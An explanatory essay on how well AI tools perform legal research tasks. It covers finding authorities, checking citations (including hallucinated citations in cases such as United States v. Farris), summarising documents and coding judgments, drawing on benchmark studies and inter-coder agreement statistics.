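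Neither study shows that lawyers would do better than AI under the stricter standard. Drozdov and colleagues tested no lawyers. The lawyers in the 2025 study often lost points because their short answers left out elements of the reference answer, and these omissions would have lowered their scores sharply under all-pass grading. AI may well now write a better answer than a lawyer working under ordinary time pressure and still leave out something necessary nearly half the time. A lawyer under that pressure would then have good reason both to use AI for the first search and not to rely on it alone.

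### Later evidence on Westlaw and Lexis

Neither study included research products from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, although many American lawyers do their research on Lexis and Westlaw. Magesh and colleagues tested products from both companies in 2024, using 202 questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on at least 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. The researchers counted false statements and unsupported citations as well as invented cases. They chose difficult questions on purpose, so the figures do not estimate how often an ordinary query would go wrong.

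Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and authority that did not apply, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38%. Westlaw's tool more often found suitable documents but misread them. These results are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not cover the newer products, Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé.

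A later independent study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested only the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, with answers from a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis's got 64%.

Lexis's tool found only 29% of the provisions it should have found. Westlaw's found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. One question was which states offer an alternative way to calculate whether a worker has earned enough to qualify for benefits. The government survey listed 38 states. Westlaw's tool named 49, including 37 of the 38, and Lexis's named 19, including 15 of the 38.

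When first collecting sources, too many results are usually better than too few, because a reviewer can't tell from the shorter list that 23 states are missing. But a list of 49 of the 50 states barely narrows the search, so the reviewer would still have to do most of the work.

The number of states in each question also mattered. When the researchers repeated 24 questions on Lexis, asking about three states at a time instead of all 50, half the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

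The same test gives a reason not to treat a human search as the standard of completeness. The researchers also tried STARA, a statutory research tool that some of them had helped build, and it scored 83%. They then checked its 181 apparent false hits against the statutes. In 135, STARA was right, and the government's attorneys, who spend more than six months on the survey, had missed the provision. The correction raised STARA's score to 92%. Since the researchers did not recheck the commercial tools' answers as fully, 83% is the fairer figure to compare with 58% and 64%.

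Thomson Reuters has evaluated its newer product, CoCounsel, itself. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is a vice president at Thomson Reuters, which also designed the benchmark, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

### Delegating the search and deciding when to stop

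Searching for sources and compiling a first list are good tasks to delegate. An AI agent can go through dozens of documents while the lawyer does something else, and it may find provisions that careful people overlook. A wrong case on the list takes only a few minutes to read. The serious risk is that the list omits a relevant source, and the lawyer can reduce that risk only through work that does not depend on the list.

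Finding the governing law starts with choosing the jurisdiction. The 2025 study provides little evidence of whether AI can do this, since the prompts supplied the jurisdiction. One prompt named the wrong one by mistake, and Vals AI reports that the lawyers and three of the four AI products caught the error. An AI system can therefore be a useful check on the lawyer's choice. But the choice often depends on facts that only the client has, such as where the sales manager was living and working in her last month.

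After the AI produces its list, the lawyer should run her own search from a different starting point, because repeating the AI's query will mostly return the same cases. She could begin with a treatise, or use a citator to see how later decisions treated *Post*. She should also search for decisions that contradict the answer she prefers. If she hopes the manager is free to take the job, she should look for decisions that enforced a non-compete against someone whose employer had dismissed them without cause. In western New York, that search should lead to *Frank*.

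Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many relevant decisions both searches missed. Suppose the AI found 12 relevant decisions and the lawyer found 10, with 8 on both lists. Her search found 8 of the AI's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found about two-thirds of everything relevant, there are about 15 relevant decisions (12 × 10 ÷ 8). The two lists together contain 14, so perhaps one is missing. If only 4 decisions were on both lists, the lists would contain 18 of an estimated 30, and about 12 would be missing.

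Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. Two searches of the same database with similar words will find the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low, so a second AI model using the same tools is a weak check. The number of cases found is also too small for a reliable estimate. A small overlap is a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap does not prove that the search is complete.

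Many agents decide when to stop searching. The agent in *Legal-R1* (2026), for example, chooses at each step whether to search statutes, search precedents or stop, and it stops when it judges that it has enough evidence to answer. But it can judge this only from what it has already found. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, the agents had three hours for each question, but 95% of the runs ended within about 50 minutes. Most of the answers were incomplete, so the agents had usually stopped too early.

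The decision to stop should therefore be the lawyer's. She can reasonably stop when all of the following are true:

1. For each issue, she has checked every legislature and court that can bind the deciding judge, and has either an authority from it or a record of a search that found none. In Rochester, that means the state legislature, the Court of Appeals and the Fourth Department.
2. She has run every authority she relies on through a citator up to the current date, and has read any later decision that limits it.
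3. She has searched for the opposite conclusion, in the words that the other side would use.
4. Her latest search, from a new starting point, found nothing that would change the answer.

How many new starting points she tries should depend on how much harm an error could do. One may be enough for a quick internal note. Before the manager decides whether to accept a year out of work or take the job and risk an injunction, it would be worth searching a second database and asking a colleague who knows New York employment law.

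Sometimes a complete search finds no controlling decision. Before *Davis* in 2023, a lawyer in Albany with the same question would have found no Third Department decision on it. The lawyer should then have recorded that result, with the date and the searches run, so that the next reader would know where to start looking for a change.

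## Producing and checking citations

A memo can rely on the right authorities and still cite them wrongly, because a citation contains several facts and any one of them can be wrong even if the rest are right. In *United States v. Washington*, 715 F.3d 975, 985 (6th Cir. 2013), the names are the parties. The opinion begins on page 975 of volume 715 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. The number 985 is the pinpoint page. The brackets contain the court, which is the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and the year.

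Someone checking that line, and the sentence it supports, has six questions to answer.

| Question | How to answer it | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the volume, reporter and page | Mechanical |
| Do the name and number belong together? | Compare the names, court and year with the opinion found | Mechanical |
| Is the page right? | Open the page and look for the point | Mechanical for a quotation, reading for a paraphrase |
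| Are the quoted words there? | Search the opinion for the exact words | Mechanical |
| Does the source support the statement? | Read the opinion | Reading |
| Is it still good law? | Run a citator, then open any decision it flags | Mechanical, then reading |

Even a mechanical check, such as opening a citation's link, can mislead. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing invented cases and attached one of the fake opinions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his order. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of the fake opinion and took a few days to remove it. Both services have also occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same volume and page. A working link is therefore weak evidence that the cited case exists, and the checker has to compare the name at the top of the opinion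 with the name in the memo.

### The three citations in *United States v. Farris*

The problem citations in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) all referred to real authorities. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial judge applied a two-level enhancement under the federal Sentencing Guidelines for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI system, which wrote a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and then filed it.

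The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them. One, attributed to the official commentary on the Guidelines, was that "[m]ere presence or knowledge of the offense" does not make someone a participant. The other two accompanied descriptions of decisions by earlier panels of the same court.

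| Check | Guidelines commentary | *Washington* | *Anthony* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the brief claimed | Mere presence is not enough | The court reversed an enhancement because "simply facilitating the offense" was insufficient | The court vacated an enhancement because there was "no evidence" that the defendant supervised anyone |
| Source exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name and number match | Yes | Yes | Yes |
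| Quoted words are there | No | No | No |
| Source supports the statement | The judges found no similar wording in any relevant authority | No: the court upheld the enhancement | No: the court vacated it over how to count participants |

Looking up the three citations would not have revealed their errors, but searching each source for the quoted words would have, in a few minutes. That search would have worked only because CoCounsel's draft put its errors in quotation marks. If the draft had paraphrased *Washington* instead, someone would have had to read pages 983 and 984, where the court upheld the enhancement.

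*Anthony* is the harder of the two cases to check. The brief correctly said that the court vacated an enhancement but gave the wrong reason, so a checker who looked only at the outcome would have approved it. The defendant had conceded that he directed and supervised others (page 698), and the court's actual reasoning is on pages 700 and 701. A citator would not have caught the error in either case, because it tracks how later courts treated a decision, and these errors were about what the decision itself said.

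Howe admitted that he had not properly verified the draft. He had worked on it for six hours, but an editor stops at sentences that read badly, and these read well. The judges ordered him to supply a copy of each authority from Westlaw or Lexis and to discuss every discrepancy, which is roughly the check he should have run before filing. The Sixth Circuit removed him from the case, holding that citing real authorities did not excuse him and that the duty to verify applies whatever tool a lawyer uses.

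### How often models produce a false citation

CoCounsel uses a legal database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models that had to answer from memory. In questions built from 1,000 real US opinions, the models had to name the authorities each court had relied on. No model scored above 7 out of 100.

That score is harsh, because a model earned nothing for naming a real, relevant case that the court did not cite. More worryingly, for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced the confident inventions but did not make the citations more accurate.

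Chen and colleagues also conclude that models check citations better than they produce them, but there is reason to doubt the evidence. A very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 0.06 at recalling citations but 90.8 at verifying whether a case was the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.4 at verification. The small model can hardly know more case law than Claude, so the task, or the AI model that graded it, probably rewarded something other than that knowledge.

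Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured the rate of false citations across eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT. They gave each model the same 92 requests for court documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations that came back. The rate was about 25% for GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

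Small error rates add up over a whole document. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and its successors may do better. But the researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. By that measure, none of the three citations in Howe's brief would count as false.

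### What automated checkers find

The same Princeton researchers then tested whether AI could find citation errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT to write them, and planted errors in half. They added 300 statements in which language models had described what a case decided. The 1,300 excerpts contain five kinds of error. The table shows two systems' recall for each kind, meaning the share of errors the system flagged.

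| Kind of error | Example | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A reporter that nobody publishes | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and number mismatched | *Boone v. Vinson* with the volume and page of *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "Resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
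| Misrepresented content | The Eighth Amendment in place of the statute that applied | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5, working as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web, had an overall recall of 84.4%. Its precision, the share of its warnings that pointed to a real error, was 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ 1.252 ≈ 0.55

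F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a checker cannot score well by flagging everything. GPT-5 raised about 207 warnings for every 100 real errors. About 84 were correct and about 122 were false alarms.

A lawyer would probably see a worse ratio of false alarms to correct warnings, because about a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, far more than in a careful lawyer's brief. GPT-5 raised roughly four false alarms for every ten sound citations. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations and one error would produce about 16 false alarms and, most likely, one correct warning. This estimate is rough because one citation can trigger several warnings.

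Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, had the best F1 score at 68.8%. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall 62.8%, so for every 100 errors it missed about 37 and raised about 20 false alarms. F1 gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but a lawyer should treat missed errors as worse, because a false alarm takes a minute or two to check against the opinion, while a missed misquotation may end up in front of a judge. She might reasonably prefer GPT-5's results despite the lower score, provided that sixteen false alarms in a row don't lead her to ignore the next warning.

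The recall for misrepresented content probably overstates how well the checker detects it. Only 42 of the 300 model-written statements were correct, and the incorrect ones appear to make up most of the examples in this category. A checker that rejected all 300 without reading them would have been right 86% of the time.

Liu and colleagues blame many of the failures on closed databases. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has them all. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the citation was made up. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, since official page numbers are often available only from commercial publishers. CourtListener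 also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so the benchmark doesn't test this.

In Canada, a single free database, CanLII, holds nearly all judgments since 2001, and a tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can't count on a free search to settle whether a case exists.

The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten human mistakes in the original briefs. One was a citation to volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276. Another was a misquotation of "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad".

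### Models that have the right page in front of them

Models can miss citation errors even when they don't have to look up the source. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the statement it was cited for. He tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on citations from real opinions and briefs. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he changed only the page number within the same case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

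One of the altered citations was for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the correct page number, 364, to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that is not on that page. It seems to have relied on the page's general subject, since both pages come from the same lawsuit over casino securities.

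In about two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed, its explanation included a claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. A lawyer who read the explanation instead of the page would become more confident in a false citation. In 92% of the missed errors that involved a quotation, the quoted words were nowhere on the page, so the "find" command in any word processor would have caught those errors.

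A stricter prompt, which required GPT-5 to check that the quoted language was on the page, raised the share of wrong pages it caught in court opinions from 56% to 69%, but also raised the share of valid citations it flagged from 12% to 17%. Some of the altered pages may also have supported the statement by chance, because legal analysts agreed with the labels only 84% to 88% of the time. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger ones are now available, but larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than two smaller Claude models, though it also raised the fewest false alarms.

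### Real sources that do not support the claim

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 72 Chinese legal research tasks. For each citation in a system's report, an automated process judges whether the source exists. It then splits whether the source supports the statement into two questions, whether the report describes the source faithfully and whether the source applies to the particular claim.

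One report misdescribed a real judgment, citing it for the proposition that a transfer of land rights within a family agreement was a gift. One of the parties had argued this, and the court had rejected the argument. A citation can also describe its source accurately and still fail to establish the point. Another report claimed that a gift of a home in a divorce agreement falls outside the usual right to revoke gifts, and cited a real article of China's contract law. The article sets out that right and a few exceptions, none of which concerns divorce.

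More searching increased the number of such errors. When the researchers gave the model Qwen3.6 Plus tools for searching statutes and cases, the case citations in its 72 reports rose from 4 to 146, and about a fifth of these could not be matched to a real case. The reports had much more legal support, but their average score for trustworthy citations fell from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1.

The researchers then had a model revise these reports. Feedback on which sources did not exist raised the score to 0.81, and feedback on all three questions raised it to 0.89. After the existence check alone, the remaining case citations were, on average, slightly less faithful and less applicable than before. The revision had removed invented cases but left misused ones in place. Part of the larger gain was to be expected, because the same automated judgments guided the revision and graded the result.

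Li and colleagues also compared two legal experts' judgments of citations to statutes. The experts always agreed on whether the source existed, but gave the same label for faithfulness only 80% of the time and for applicability 88% of the time. Judging faithfulness and applicability requires opening the source, but two competent readers who do so may still disagree.

### A formatting request that produced a false citation

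Formatting a citation looks like the safest task to delegate, because the research is finished. In spring 2025, the law firm Latham & Watkins was defending Anthropic, which makes Claude, against Concord and other music publishers. Anthropic's expert, Olivia Chen, gave evidence about how large a sample of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over. One of the firm's lawyers used Google to find a statistics article that supported her, and another, Ivana Dukanovic, gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation.

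*Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces a citation as filed, which credits Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel with "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data". No such article exists. The citation's journal, year and link were correct for the real article, "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke.

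The firm had checked the citation by hand. According to Dukanovic (2025), *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, the reviewers clicked the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's statement, and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. They also missed two smaller wording errors introduced into other citations during formatting. The title and authors were easier to check than whether the article supported Chen, but the reviewers missed them, perhaps because they had opened the article to check that support and looked at little else.

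In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (Northern District of California, 2025), Magistrate Judge van Keulen called a citation in Chen's declaration "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She accepted that a person had found a real article, but could not see how a manual check had missed a completely different title. She struck the paragraph that relied on the citation.

Dahl and Martínez (2025) open *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* with this episode as an example of AI failing at drudgery. They write that the lawyer gave the chatbot the correct publication title and year as well as the link. In Dukanovic's sentence, however, those words describe the citation that Claude returned, and the only input she mentions is the link. If Claude had only a link, it had to find the title and authors before it could format them, so the task was partly research. The declaration does not state whether Claude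 opened the page. Dahl and Martínez quote Dukanovic's words correctly but change their meaning, an error no text search would catch.

Dahl and Martínez tested formatting alone. They gave six leading models complete and accurate details of a source and asked for a citation that follows the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual of more than 500 pages. On average the models got it entirely right 42.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 51.3%. Even a word in the wrong typeface counted as an error, so many of the failures would not have misled anyone.

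One AI model cited *Campbell v. Ins. Serv. Agency* as "Robert v. Campbell". Another gave a volume and page number for a decision that no reporter had published. A third shortened "reversed on other grounds" to "reversed", which would lead a reader to think, wrongly, that a higher court had rejected the point for which the case was cited.

Giving the models the rules raised the best accuracy only to 63.1%. Accuracy reached 85.5% when a model picked out the parties, court, date and other elements, and a fixed program assembled them according to the rules. Law students also did better than the models available in 2025. At four of five law reviews that set a *Bluebook* test for aspiring editors, the AI scored below every student the review accepted.

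### Which checks to give to software

Software should check whatever can be verified by comparing two pieces of text before a person does. A program can look up every citation in a full commercial database, compare the names, title, court and year with the record, search each source for the quoted words, and report the page where it finds them. It can also run each case through a citator. Simple lookups and text searches are better for this than asking a language model, because they cannot invent a supporting sentence. If the program finds no record, the citation is unresolved, and a person should look for it elsewhere before calling it false. The program should repeat the comparison after any AI formatting, which can corrupt a correct citation.

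A language model is useful for a further check of each statement against the page it cites. Its warnings are worth following up, but a person should still read the pages it approves, because models often approve a page that is on the right subject but does not support the statement.

A person has to open the source for everything that remains:

- whether the source supports the statement, including how firmly the memo puts it
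- whether the page is right when the memo paraphrases
- whether a quotation means the same thing in its original setting
- whether a later decision flagged by the citator affects the point in question.

Checking a citation to a case means reading the cited page and enough of the surrounding text to tell whether the words come from the court, a party's argument or a dissent. It also means finding out who won and why. Knowing who won would have been enough to expose the error in *Washington*, but exposing the error in *Anthony* also required knowing why.

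## Organising, summarising and comparing sources

After finding the authorities, a lawyer has to organise them. She may extract facts and dates from each document, arrange the dates in a chronology, summarise a decision in a paragraph, or compare several decisions in a table. A client who does business in many states may need a survey of how each state treats the same rule. Academic researchers do similar work on a larger scale, called *coding*, in which they record the same features of hundreds or thousands of judgments, such as who won and why, so that they can count them.

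Organising, summarising and comparing sources all leave out most of each document, and choosing what to leave out can settle a legal question. The work is not purely clerical, even though the answers are already in the documents.

### Three non-compete cases in a table

Suppose the Rochester sales manager's lawyer asks an AI system to compare three of the decisions she has found. A *material fact* is a fact that affected the court's decision, and the *rule* is the general standard the court applied. A correct table might look like this.

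| Case | Court | Date | Outcome on this point | Material facts | Rule | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post* | Court of Appeals | 1979 | For the workers | Discharge without cause; loss of earned pensions for joining a competitor | A non-compete must be reasonable | An employer that discharges workers without cause may not take their earned pensions because they compete |
| *Frank* | Appellate Division, Fourth Department | 2019 | For the employer | Dismissal of a worker with a non-compete | The reasonableness test still applies after a dismissal | Dismissal alone does not void a non-compete |
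| *Arencibia* | Trial court, Manhattan | 2025 | For the worker | Dismissal without cause; three-year restriction | Dismissal without cause voids a non-compete | The employer could not enforce this restriction |

Filling in the court and date only requires copying them from the opinions, so anyone who does it will enter the same words. Recording the outcome is nearly as simple, but a worker can win on one point and lose on another in the same judgment, so the lawyer has to specify which point she means.

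The material facts are different, because the choice of which facts to include affects how widely a holding applies. If the AI system left the pensions out of the *Post* row, the cell would read "Discharge without cause; workers joined a competitor". That would be true, but the holding that fits those facts is much wider: an employer that discharges someone without cause cannot stop them competing. The First Department reads the case this way, and under its reading the manager could take the job. Whoever fills in that cell therefore takes a side in the split between New York's appellate departments, even though the column looks like a plain record of events.

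*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for AI in judicial work, points out that the importance of a fact depends on the legal framework that applies. According to *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a dataset of Singapore judgments, extracting a legal principle also depends on interpreting the argument, because courts usually embed principles in their reasoning, among comparisons with other cases and discussions of policy. Yet the project had a language model cut each judgment's facts to two or three sentences, keeping the "legally salient" ones. The model therefore had to decide which facts mattered legally, as it did for the *Post* cell.

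### How well AI extracts and summarises

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compared four commercial tools with lawyers on document tasks. As in the company's later study of legal research, law firms supplied the questions and the lawyers worked without generative AI. These lawyers did not know they were in a study. An AI model graded each response by checking it for every element of the reference answer.

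| Task | Questions | Lawyers | Best AI tool | Weakest AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 30 | 71.1% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Summarising a document | 20 | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% |
| Building a chronology | 10 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 66.9% |

The lead in extraction could be chance, since both scores have a margin of error of about three points. The lead in summarising is too large to be chance, but it partly reflects length. The lawyers wrote tersely, and a summary lost marks for each listed fact it left out. One response, on a new rule about reporting suspicious financial activity, lost a quarter of its marks for omitting a $5,000 threshold. Whether a one-paragraph summary needs that number depends on the reader.

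The tools often stopped searching too early. When asked for any text disclaiming warranties in a contract, every tool found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three. Another question was how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, at a deposition. The second page of the transcript lists three lawyers for her and two for the company, but on page 14 the company's lawyers explain that they also represent her as chief executive. Only one AI tool found the right answer, which was five.

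The question closest to a comparison table required 40 fields from three credit agreements. CoCounsel got 61.7% of the fields right, the lawyers 39.2%, and the other tools between 11.7% and 40%. This was a single question, but it suggests that filling in a large table by hand is not a safe alternative to using AI.

Chronologies were harder to produce than they look because they require deciding which events to include. Even for a five-page National Labor Relations Board decision, the average score was 78.2%.

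The scores are a poor guide to what a lawyer can buy today, because these products are almost two years old and vendors could withdraw before publication. Most of the documents were contracts, official guidance and transcripts rather than judgments, but a later study of judgments found the same tendency to leave things out.

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek V3 to divide Italian tax judgments into the separate legal issues each court decided, with the facts, sources, reasoning and outcome for each. Two experts with doctorates in tax law checked 50 judgments. Of the 78 issues the model listed, only four were not in the judgments. But it found only 60% to 82% of the issues the experts had listed, depending on the expert and the set of judgments. It missed some partly because it had been told to list the main issues, "typically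 one or two".

The experts differed too. On the 20 judgments that both read, one listed 47 issues and the other listed 37 of the same issues. A reviewer who compared the model's summary with the second expert's list would therefore have missed ten issues that the first expert considered real. The attraction of the method is its price, about $1,150 for the model to process 328,605 judgments.

### Highlighting the text or summarising it

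Even an accurate summary can fail to help. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment they ran with 206 American law students in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Each student read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, a copy with important words highlighted by AI, both, or neither.

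Students given only the highlighting finished in an average of 941 seconds, 29.7% less than the 1,338 seconds for those with no help. The summary alone saved no time, and adding it to the highlighting slowed students down. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The statistical test could rule out a difference of about seven percentage points between the best and worst groups, but not a smaller one.

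The summaries were probably too short to be useful. According to one, the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false information, but readers were asked for details such as the state in which the debt collector had an address. A longer summary might have saved time, but readers would have relied on it for the answers. With highlighting, readers still see the original text, so they check the source as they use it.

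The experiment does not show what happens when the AI is wrong, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had judged ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints they started with, 58 met that standard.

### Coding hundreds of judgments

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often New York courts enforce non-competes after a dismissal. She might have a model code 400 judgments and compare a sample of its answers with a lawyer's. Simply counting how often they agree can mislead, because two coders sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

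κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the lawyer and the model both code 100 judgments and agree on 90. If each recorded "enforced" in half of the judgments, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. If each recorded "enforced" in 90 of the judgments, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and kappa would be only 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

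A widely used scale, reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026), labels a kappa of 0.44 "moderate" agreement and 0.80 "substantial", although the coders agreed on 90 judgments both times. *The Law of Stop* (2026), whose own data fell mostly into one category, therefore advises reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate.

*Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2026) used kappa to compare law students with GPT-5.6 on 200 Slovak judgments about driving under the influence. Two students coded each judgment independently, and another person settled their disagreements without seeing the model's output. This produced the reference answers. The researchers also ran the model twice to see whether it gave the same answers.

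| Feature of the case (κ) | Student with student | Model with itself | Model with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Type of road | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Status of driving licence | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Reason for the police check | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The model was excellent at transcription, locating the date of the offence in 98.5% of the judgments. But it chose the right category for why the police had stopped the driver only 15.6% of the time. The students also had trouble with that feature, because they disagreed about whether erratic driving pointed to suspected intoxication or to a traffic violation. Licence status was difficult because, when a judgment did not mention a problem with the licence, the coder had to decide whether to infer that it was valid.

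The model's answers agreed with each other far more than with the reference answers, so running it twice would be a weak check. Using several models may not help much either, because models that learned from similar data can make the same mistakes. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models classified passages of privacy policies and agreed with one another at 0.86 on a multi-coder version of kappa. The same method scored 0.63 against human labels on an established set of such passages.

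Better instructions helped more. After Knap and colleagues clarified their definitions, the share of categories the model got right rose from 52% to 70%, and from 40% to 92% for the substance used. Some of the gain may have come from the reference answers, which also changed. The students agreed much more than before on the reason for the police check, but the model's accuracy on it fell from 22% to 16%. The researchers ran the model with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more.

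They then tested the model on 200 judgments about driving while banned, this time with fixed categories and answer formats. The model's agreement with the reference answers, measured by kappa, was above 0.9 for seven of the eleven features, including the date of the offence and the length of the ban. For additional traffic violations, it was 0.08. These violations were rare, and both the students and the model tended to overlook them rather than put them in the wrong category.

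Earlier studies fit this division between copying and interpreting. University of Groningen Library's *Open access publication in the spotlight* (2026) describes a study that compared how GPT-4o and law students extracted information from decisions of a United Nations human rights committee. The model matched the students on basic features but missed citations, especially complex ones, and its answers varied when the researchers repeated the request. The students were better at finding citations but made careless errors and formatted their answers inconsistently.

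A model's success at one kind of legal interpretation is weak evidence about another, so a researcher has to test it on her own categories. Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data*, found that GPT-4 did about as well as trained law students at analysing how court opinions interpret legal concepts when given the same kind of written guidelines. But Koenecke and colleagues review other work in which GPT-4 struggled to identify the style of reasoning in US Supreme Court opinions, even with the instructions written for human coders, while a much smaller model trained on experts' examples came close to human performance.

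Human classifications are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), trained coders' agreement on whether a judgment's reasoning was formalistic reached a kappa of 0.65, and a co-author with legal training settled the disagreements. A model that matched those coders perfectly would be no more reliable than they were at identifying formalistic reasoning.

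### Identifying the holding

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models can recognise a holding. Judges often follow a citation with a short note of what the cited case held. The test hid that note in 5,314 passages from US opinions and had models choose from five possible holdings. The best of six generative models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose correctly 88.2% of the time.

Demir then replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the passages with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none of these". The generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages, depending on the model. Demir also tested four models that return a probability for each option instead of text. These picked a holding in 30% to 61% of the same passages. The most cautious of the four, Jev, also rejected all the options in 26% of the passages that did contain the right one.

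These were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, and they were given only the citing passage, not the cited opinion. A stronger model with the full opinion should do better. The result is still a reason for caution with tables, which have a "holding" cell for every case whether or not the court decided the point. A model may fill that cell with something plausible even when the prompt allows it to be left empty.

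Some evidence suggests that AI can do the larger job of synthesis. In *LLM as a Law Professor*, Engel and Kruse had language models write a full legal commentary on freedom of assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights, and rated the results as equal to the best human commentaries. But they used text-comparison measures and another language model for the ratings, with no human graders. The ratings are weak evidence that the models stated each holding neither too broadly nor too narrowly, which the *Post* row depends on.

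### Which cells need a person to read the decision

AI can fill in each judgment's court, date and parties, and a person can check a sample. The same goes for facts that the judgment states outright, such as the length of a restriction, if the model quotes the passage and writes "not stated" instead of guessing when a fact is missing. AI can also classify outcomes once the lawyer has specified the point at issue and the categories, for example "enforced", "enforced in part", "not enforced" and "not decided".

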